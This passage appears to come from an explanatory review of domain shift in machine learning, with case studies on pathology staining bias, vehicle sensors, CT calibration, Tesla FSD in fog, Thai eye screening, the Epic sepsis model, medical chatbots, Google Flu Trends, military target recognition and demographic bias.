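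According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those with larger training sets tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Fine-tuning raises the scores further. The ten models of Filiot and colleagues rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average, and the models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) converged towards 0.9.

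These averages leave out many patches. On Camelyon, the lymph-node dataset, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted towards the index, depending on the model. Different models were thus graded on different patches. They proposed a margin that every patch receives:

margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

Here a is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from another centre, and b is the average distance to the five nearest with a different class from the same centre. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the centre outweighs the tissue for that patch. These are some of their results on Camelyon:

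| Model | Slides in training | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.11 | 35.4% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

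The correlation with training-set size looks like a weak practical guide. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and came last among the 20 models, while CONCH, trained on 21,400 slides and on image captions, tied for first. A model may learn less about staining from a million slides from a few laboratories than from a smaller, more varied collection, and the training methods also differ.

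As a control, Grisi and colleagues included a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin was 0.05, better than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue. Some of the specialised models probably learned about stains and scanners along with the tissue.

PathoROB treats each medical centre as one source of variation, although a centre combines a staining recipe, a scanner and a population of patients. Filiot and colleagues found that in Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Dutch slides, the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the two with other scanners each formed their own. This points to the scanner as the source of the variation, but five hospitals are too few to be sure. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (Schoenpflug,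 van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations rarely trace a change in performance to a particular property of the stain, and proposes simulating stains with known, measured properties.

### When the laboratory predicts the diagnosis

A model can encode which laboratory a sample came from without its answers depending on that information. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate biopsies from nine patients at one hospital, and a classifier could usually identify the slide a patch came from. The classifier was most accurate with one model, at 90% against 11% for guessing, and that model was also the best at grading cancer on slides it had not seen. It had trained only on prostate tissue, which may have helped with both. The ranking is uncertain with only nine patients, and a slide's identity includes the patient's biology as well as the stain, but the result is a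 reason not to treat every trace of the source as a defect.

The trace becomes dangerous when it predicts the label, as the hospital did for the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues. Grisi and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the link between hospital and diagnosis. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of 400 prostate slides from two hospitals, keeping the numbers of cancers, benign slides and slides per hospital fixed. At first, the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis. In ten steps, they shifted the mix of diagnoses at each hospital until the hospital completely determined the diagnosis. At each step, they tested the classifiers on slides from the same two hospitals in balanced proportions. Averaged over the whole range, classifiers built on Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, and those built on MOOZY lost 6.5%.

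In the same experiment with patches, the margin predicted the retained accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 in the three PathoROB datasets. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, the correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, because new equipment and new patients also caused errors.

Results are more encouraging when researchers hold the tissue constant. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several still performed well, particularly after a few slides with varied stains were added to the training set. These experiments isolate the effect of the equipment, so they cannot show what happens when the equipment and the diagnosis vary together, as they often do in collected data.

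### Lidar and cameras on vehicles

Driving systems face the same problem with lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Its beams fan out at fixed vertical angles, so fewer of them hit an object that is farther away. Two widely used public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, used different lidar sensors. KITTI's has 64 beams roughly 0.4 degrees apart, while nuScenes's has 32 beams roughly 1.3 degrees apart. A car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 40 metres covers about 2.1 degrees of height, so five beams from KITTI's sensor would hit it, compared with one or two from nuScenes's.

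A detector trained on data from the denser sensor has learned to recognize a car from five rows of points. In the sparser data, the same car resembles something smaller or much farther away, so the detector may miss it. Engineers can imitate the sparse sensor by deleting beams from the dense recordings before training, but they cannot restore points that the sparse sensor never measured.

Differences in mounting height are easier to correct. If one vehicle carries its lidar 1.7 metres above the road and another 2.5 metres, every car in the second recording sits 0.8 metres lower relative to the sensor. A detector that learned the usual height of cars from the first recording will place its boxes badly in the second, but adding 0.8 metres to every vertical coordinate in the second recording removes the difference exactly.

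A similar correction works for cameras. An object of height H at distance Z spans f × H / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A 1.5-metre car at 30 metres therefore spans 50 pixels on a camera with f = 1,000 and 100 pixels on one with f = 2,000. A network that learned to judge distance by size from the first camera's images would place the car at 15 metres when given the second camera's image. Since the manufacturer knows both focal lengths, it can correct this by halving the width and height of the second camera's images, though this loses some detail.

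Differences in location make it harder to tell how much of a measured performance drop comes from the sensor. KITTI was recorded in Germany and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore, so the roads and cars also change when a detector is trained on one dataset and tested on the other. To isolate the sensor's effect, engineers would have to mount both lidars on one vehicle and record the same streets.

### From simulated to real images

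Simulators supply driving scenes that are expensive or dangerous to record, and their labels are exact because the program placed every object. However, a basic renderer computes only the light arriving from the scene and does not model the rest of the recording process.

Photons arrive at random, so the count in a camera sensor cell that collects N of them on average varies by about the square root of N. In daylight a cell might collect 10,000 photons and vary by 1%, while at dusk it might collect 100 and vary by 10%. A renderer that leaves out this noise produces night scenes as clean as day scenes, and a network trained on them may learn to find pedestrians by faint, smooth contrasts that real noise would hide. Similarly, simulated lidar can show a return from every surface, when real pulses often pass through glass or come back from black paint too weakly to detect.

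Engineers can measure a real camera's blur, noise and compression and add them to the simulated images. This doesn't correct problems in the simulated scene, such as pedestrians who all walk upright and wear similar clothes. Anyone who reports a drop in performance from simulated to real images needs to separate the effect of the sensor from that of the scene, for instance by rebuilding a recorded street in the simulator and comparing the detector's output on both versions.

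Mixing data sources in a training set can also correlate the sensor with the label. If ordinary traffic footage comes from real cameras and all the crash footage comes from a simulator, the detector can learn to identify crashes by the absence of camera noise. It may then miss a real crash, because real footage contains that noise.

### What calibration can correct

CT has an advantage over most imaging because its pixel values are meant to be physical measurements. They are given in Hounsfield units, which express how strongly a material weakens X-rays, with water at 0 and air at −1,000. The same bone can still give different readings. *Addressing Challenges of Opportunistic Computed Tomography Bone Mineral Density Analysis* (2023) explains that the reading depends on the energy and number of the X-ray photons, the patient's position in the scanner, the resolution and other effects.

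Differences in CT scanners and their settings matter when software screens for osteoporosis, a loss of bone that often goes unnoticed until a fracture. Such software could measure bone in scans that hospitals already perform for other reasons, with no extra radiation. *Deep Learning-based Opportunistic CT Osteoporosis Screening and the Establishment of Normative Values* (Westerhoff, Gyftopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports these measurements for 538,946 scans of 283,499 patients, made on 43 scanner models at six tube voltages, which set the energy of the X-rays. Readings at 80 and 120 kilovolts differed by 23%, while readings from different scanner models differed by less than 10%.

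Calcium weakens lower-energy X-rays more, so the spine reads higher at 80 kilovolts than at 120. A spine that reads 120 on a 120-kilovolt scan would read about 148 on an 80-kilovolt scan. If the software flagged everyone below 135, it would flag this patient at 120 kilovolts but not at 80. The researchers developed a statistical correction for voltage and scanner model so that one set of thresholds could work for all the scans.

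The older way to calibrate a scanner is to scan a phantom, an object containing inserts of known density. Suppose inserts of 100 and 200 milligrams per cubic centimetre read 130 and 250 units. A straight line through those two points converts any other reading, so 190 units, halfway between, means 150 milligrams per cubic centimetre. *Improved prediction of incident vertebral fractures using opportunistic QCT compared to DXA* (2019) describes such conversions for five scanners. Two were already out of service, so the researchers had to use old scans with a phantom underneath the patient. The conversions for these two contained an extra offset of about 15 units, probably because of the phantom's position.

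A phantom has a known density that is the same at every hospital, so scanning it shows how the scanner affects the reading. Patients' true densities are unknown, which makes a correction estimated from patients less certain. If one hospital's patients average 150 units and another's average 130, the second hospital's scanner may read low, or its patients may be older. Adding 20 to all its readings would be right in the first case but would hide real bone loss in the second. Westerhoff and colleagues found that readings also varied with age, sex and race, and voltage varies with patient size because operators tend to use lower voltages for smaller patients. A statistical correction has to separate these influences, which is possible only if similar patients were scanned on different scanners and at different settings.

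The study's strongest accuracy figure, over 99% agreement with radiologists, measures whether the software placed its measuring region correctly in the bone. The osteoporosis thresholds came from World Health Organization prevalence figures, so they should flag about the right number of people, but not necessarily the right people. According to RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* (2026), patients flagged on CT still typically get a dedicated bone-density test. The wider field has done less external validation. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 36% of 57 studies.

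Even a perfectly calibrated device makes errors that depend on the person being measured. A pulse oximeter, for example, passes light through the skin, so the skin can affect the reading. Converting the data also cannot restore detail that a device never recorded, such as the detail in an overexposed patch of sky.

Pathology usually lacks a known reference. Software can shift a slide's colours towards a standard, but one hospital's slides may be darker because they contain more dye or because the tumours are denser, with more nuclei. de Jong and colleagues expect that nobody can fully remove information about the centre from an embedding afterwards without bias, because patients differ between centres and information about the centre overlaps with information about the patients. Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues combined colour standardisation with a correction of the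 embeddings, and accuracy still dropped between centres. A laboratory can get closer to the CT situation by scanning the same slides on its old and new scanners, since any difference between the two images then comes from the equipment.

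## Differences in weather, workplace, users and time

The same device can deliver very different inputs from one day to the next. There may be fog on the road, or a nurse may have to use the camera in a bright room. Users also affect what a system receives, and their habits change over the years. Calibration does little to correct these differences because the device is already working as intended.

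### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and daylight scattered towards the lens lays a grey veil over the rest. The car's contrast with its background falls exponentially with its distance d:

contrast = original contrast × e^(−βd)

The coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. On a clear day with 10 kilometres of visibility, a car 50 metres ahead keeps over 98% of its contrast. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, it keeps 22%. A driver at 100 km/h needs close to 100 metres to react and stop, and at that distance in the same fog, the car keeps only about 5% of its contrast. Low sun also reduces contrast, because stray light inside the lens spreads across the picture.

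A picture of a car hidden by fog looks much like a picture of an empty road, so a detector's failure to find a car is weak evidence that the road is clear without an estimate of how far the camera can see.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla's earlier approach also used radar, which passes through fog with little loss because its waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide. But radar records little detail, and reflections from bridges and signs can make a car brake unnecessarily. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that cameras were precise enough to do without radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. It also sent its cars a software update with a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and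 warn the driver.

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

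NHTSA had identified nine incidents by the time it closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

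Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Using the raw counts cannot restore overexposed areas, but it may recover detail that ordinary image processing discards.

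NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles on the day it closed the first stage. The agency is concerned about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and will examine six more recent incidents. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, makes 24 requests of Tesla. In one, the agency asks about two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, including how large the training, validation and test sets were and how many examples in each showed fog, glare or airborne dust. Such software is itself a model, so it can have its own domain gap. If its training data contained thousands of examples of dirty lenses but few of dust clouds, it could work well in tests and still fail to detect poor visibility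 in dust.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for the numbers of correct and false alarms and for the decision thresholds. Tesla faces the same trade-off as a hospital in setting these thresholds. If the threshold is low, the system warns drivers in every light haze and they learn to ignore it, while if it is high, the warning comes too late. NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

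Drivers are the backup, so their expectations matter. The letter quotes posts in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". On its website, Tesla tells drivers in smaller print that they must actively supervise. A driver who believes the posts sees less reason to take over when fog appears.

Tesla's replies were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the radar document, the details of each crash and the changes to reduce needless braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about training data. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the analysis.

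Nine crashes show that a failure occurs, but not how often. People crash in fog too, so comparing FSD with human drivers would require the miles each covers in poor visibility. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. The crash count is also uncertain, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting. Nor is it certain that radar would have prevented any particular crash. The evidence is much stronger that the warning system often failed in the conditions it was meant to detect.

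### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Indoors, lighting and the internet connection can matter as much as fog does on a road. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Thailand has millions of people with diabetes and only a few hundred retina specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away. Patients may wait weeks for a result. Google developed a model that could grade a photograph within minutes.

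In a 2019 study by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, the model found 97% of the cases that needed a referral in a set of more than 25,000 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, while human graders found 74%. The test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade, so it did not show how well the model would work if clinics supplied unclear ones.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the system in use at eleven Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, and nurses with long queues took the photographs wherever there was space. As a safeguard, the model rejected poor images instead of assessing them. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

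Rejecting dark images makes sense for accuracy, but it caused problems in the clinic. Under the original procedure, a patient whose image was rejected had to see an eye specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even if the eye was healthy. This frustrated nurses, who could see that some of the rejected photographs were clear enough for a human reader to tell that the eye was healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip to be unnecessary.

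The internet connection also caused delays, because the images went to a remote server and an upload could take 60 to 90 seconds. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours during a screening day, and staff saw about 100 patients instead of the planned 200. These problems affect how many people with eye disease the programme finds, but not the model's sensitivity or specificity, which researchers calculate from the images it grades. If a model detects 97% of disease in the images it accepts but accepts only 79% of them, it detects about 77% of the disease in all the images, assuming that disease is equally common among the rejected ones. Whether the programme finds the disease in patients whose images were rejected depends on what follow-up they receive.

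Google's team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, and a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a prospective study (one that follows patients as they arrive) of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists reading the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The model's accuracy therefore carried over to the clinics, and the early trouble came mainly from the conditions in which it was used.

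### A sepsis alarm that depended on doctors

The Epic sepsis model fared worse. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that uses those records to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic had developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outsiders published a thorough test of it.

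Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold in the range that Epic recommended, it raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18%), of which about 843 involved sepsis, so its precision was 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, which put its sensitivity at 33%.

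The difference in performance between hospitals also depends on what counts as a prediction. Hospital records contain what doctors did as well as the patient's condition. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture and antibiotics, and these orders appear in the data. A model that uses them can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but alarms based on this shortcut come too late to help.

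Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested this in 2024 on 77,582 hospital stays. When they used the model's scores from the whole stay, its AUC was 0.87. When they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53, which is close to guessing. The hospital and the model were the same in all three calculations, so much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's could come from timing and the definition of sepsis, and much less from differences in patients.

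Epic objected in 2021 that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, and that the Michigan researchers had not accounted for this. In 2022, Casey Ross reported for the medical news site STAT that Epic had revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on antibiotic orders, and had advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. These changes address the right problems, but local training fits the model to a hospital's current habits of ordering and recording, which can change again.

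### Members of the public and medical chatbots

A doctor usually writes the test questions for medical chatbots, including the relevant facts and leaving out most irrelevant ones. A worried person at home with the same illness may mention only one of four symptoms and ask whether it could be stress, so the model receives a different input from the one it was tested on.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a different large language model (LLM) to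 talk to: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario:

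| | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Named a relevant condition during a conversation | Chose the right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named one in a third of their responses, the control group did so in about 47%.

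On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation (the middle column). This loss of 26 percentage points came before the participant decided anything. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily reduce this second, larger loss.

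Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain.

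The second loss occurred because participants had to choose among the suggested conditions without medical training. A conversation contained 2.21 suggestions on average, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than the full set of suggestions. Most people can't recognise the right diagnosis in a list of two or three, though a doctor might.

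Bean and colleagues tried two ways to predict this result without recruiting 1,298 people, and neither worked well. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' responses were correct. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the human results. A language model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than most people do.

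These results may not carry over fully to real patients, because the participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may report it more carefully than someone who has read about one. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3's advantage over its users on this measure was small enough to be chance. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, and those of late 2026 are several generations ahead. Newer models may well ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first loss, and they may give one clear recommendation, which would reduce the second. The exact percentages should not be applied to them without a new trial.

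Results with trained users differ widely. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those who had a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. Medical students know which facts belong in a question and can judge whether an answer fits, so they lose less information both when they question the model and when they use its answers. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. The difficulty of the cases, the model and the way the trial supplied the information probably all matter.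 The student trial therefore doesn't refute the Oxford result, which came from different users doing a different task.

### When a model's world changes

A system's performance can also decline, sometimes within weeks, while it stays in the same place with the same users. In a separate study of 24 American hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the number of Epic sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient more than doubled. COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does. The hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study counted alerts, not errors, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan's hospital nevertheless switched its alerts off.

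Google Flu Trends is a clearer case of measured decay, because its estimates could later be checked against official figures. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from Google searches, the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to publish the official figures, so a faster estimate would have been useful. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for a later flu season that the engineers had held back for testing.

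In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and colleagues reported that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were about twice the official figure. Official figures that were already weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google's up-to-date search data did.

Lazer and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that with so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match the flu by accident because they were popular in winter. Searches for high-school basketball were one example, which the engineers had removed by hand. Such terms fail when flu arrives out of season, and the original version missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The second is that Google kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches,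 and later to show possible diagnoses to people who had typed in symptoms. Both changes could lead healthy or mildly ill people to search for flu. The same search was then a weaker sign of illness than before, which is an example of concept shift. Heavy news coverage of flu may have had the same effect.

Nobody outside Google could check how much each cause contributed, because the company did not publish its search terms. The regular direction of the error matters more in practice, because an estimate that is too high nearly every week is easy to correct if someone compares it with the official figures as they arrive. Lazer and colleagues found that combining the estimates with the official figures worked better than using either alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Many systems have no reliable answers to compare with, even late ones, so a similar decline in accuracy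 could continue unnoticed.

### Exercises, peacetime and combat

Military systems have the least suitable training data of the cases here. Armed forces spend most of their time at peace, so they mostly record exercises, patrols and test ranges. In a 2021 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel examined how data problems could make autonomous military systems fail. He describes conflict zones as harsh, changeable and adversarial, and argues that they will always vary more than the limited data used to build and test a system. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because engineers can be sure that some will occur but cannot predict which ones or when.

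Data from military exercises differs from data from combat. Exercises follow safety rules, so vehicles keep their distance and nobody fires live ammunition at the sensors. The "enemy" often drives friendly vehicles, because real enemy vehicles are hard to obtain. In combat, smoke and dust cover the scene, damaged vehicles lose their usual shape, and jamming can interrupt the data. Combat labels are also less reliable, because often nobody can inspect the site after a strike to check whether the system identified the target correctly, whereas the organisers of an exercise know where every vehicle was.

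Few public measurements exist, and most come from officials' remarks. Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program had been trained on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. Major General Daniel Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25% of the time when tested on images of several missiles from almost directly above, although its confidence score was about 90%. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the military's Maven system, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. Neither set of figures comes with a published test, so they are only rough indications of a problem.

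An enemy poses a different kind of problem from fog, because an opponent who learns what a system misses will do more of it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection software on US Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. The engineers' test data had contained people who walked, so any score on those data would have been useless for predicting how the system would perform against people trying to avoid detection. Reweighting doesn't help here, because nobody knows in advance how often an enemy will choose each trick.

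Real combat footage is no longer scarce in Ukraine, which weakens one part of this argument. Max Hunder reported for Reuters in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022. The footage shows real smoke, camouflage and enemy vehicles. But it comes from one war, with its own terrain and equipment, and both armies keep changing their methods. A model trained on it should do better in Ukraine than one trained on exercises, at least until tactics change again, but that advantage may not carry over to a war at sea or in a jungle.

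## Groups of people who are scarce in the data

A system can work well on average but badly for some groups of people. The group with the worst results is often scarce in the training data, but scarcity is only one of four causes. The group's labels may be less accurate, a sensor may measure its members less well, or a single decision threshold may suit most people but not them. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, collecting more readings from a biased sensor does not remove the bias.

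### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a group counts in proportion to its share of the data. If a group makes up 5% of the data, cutting its error rate by 10 percentage points lowers the average by 0.5 points, the same as cutting everyone else's error rate by just over half a point.

In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues isolated this effect with chest X-rays. They trained networks on sets with different shares of men and women and tested each network on both sexes. The networks did worse on whichever sex was scarce, even when it made up a quarter of the training images.

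Skin-disease classifiers can also do worse on dark skin. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published a test set of 656 photographs of biopsy-confirmed skin conditions. Three existing classifiers separated malignant from benign cases with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on light skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on dark skin, where 0.50 is no better than chance. Further training on some of these photographs closed the gap, which suggests that the scarcity of dark skin in the training data had caused much of it. The test set contained only about 50 malignant cases on dark skin, so the exact figures are uncertain. All three classifiers also did much worse on light skin than in their original tests, so skin tone was not the only problem.

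### Labels that understate illness

Many American health systems have used software to choose patients for extra care. One widely used program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated higher costs as a sign of greater need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

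Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that 17.7% of the patients whom the program selected automatically were Black. If it had treated equally sick patients equally, the figure would have been 46.5%. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing it against its own labels would not have revealed the problem.

Labels can also be wrong more often for one group. In a 2024 study by Matthew Groh and colleagues, dermatologists diagnosed 38% of skin-disease photographs correctly and primary-care doctors 19%. Both were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. If doctors label training images from photographs alone, a classifier learns their mistakes as correct answers.

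Written records may carry a similar bias. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) warns that staff can document illness differently depending on a patient's race, which could affect labels taken from the notes. The study could not measure this because the data controllers did not let researchers link the notes to patients' identities.

### Pulse oximeters and the models that use their readings

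A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared, so the ratio of the two absorptions indicates how much oxygen the blood carries. The device uses only the part of the signal that varies with the pulse, which should cancel out the effect of skin colour but does so imperfectly. Manufacturers also calibrated many devices on volunteers who mostly had light skin.

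In a 2020 study, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at nearly the same time. Doctors often consider readings of 92% to 96% acceptable. Among the study's Michigan patients, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of readings in that range from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

A rule or model that uses an oximeter reading inherits its error. A 2022 study by Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues examined COVID-19 patients, for whom a low oxygen level helped decide who qualified for certain drugs. Among qualifying patients the oximeter had not yet identified, it was about 29% less likely at any given time to identify a Black patient than a white patient.

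Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will soon need oxygen. If the correct answers come from blood tests, the model could learn that an oximeter reading of 93% means different things for different patients, as long as its inputs contain enough information to tell them apart. If the answers come from later oximeter readings, the oximeter's bias affects both the inputs and the answers. The model can then score well on a held-out test set while missing the patients whose oxygen the oximeter overstates.

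Errors can also come from the camera. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from around the world. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the software is more likely to miss a true match when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed or those of fair-skinned people are overexposed. Better lighting can correct this without changing the software.

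Recording the same people on different devices separates the effect of the device from that of the people, just as scanning the same pathology slides on different scanners separates the effect of the scanner from that of the slides. *FairDomain* (2024) created a medical image dataset with two types of scan from each patient.

### One threshold for everyone

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It counts two photographs as a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. If the software was trained on few faces from a group, it may have learned too little about what distinguishes those faces from one another. Photographs of two strangers from that group then get higher scores, so the software wrongly matches such pairs more often. NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of these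 higher scores, which occur even with good photographs.

The owner could compensate by setting a higher threshold for that group. But systems normally use a single threshold because, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

Suppose a camera compares 100,000 passers-by with a watch list, and none of them is on it:

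| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| False alert rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alerts | 90 | 100 |

Group B is a tenth of the crowd but receives 100 of the 190 false alerts. The overall false alert rate is 0.19%, which looks reassuring and is much closer to group A's rate than to group B's.

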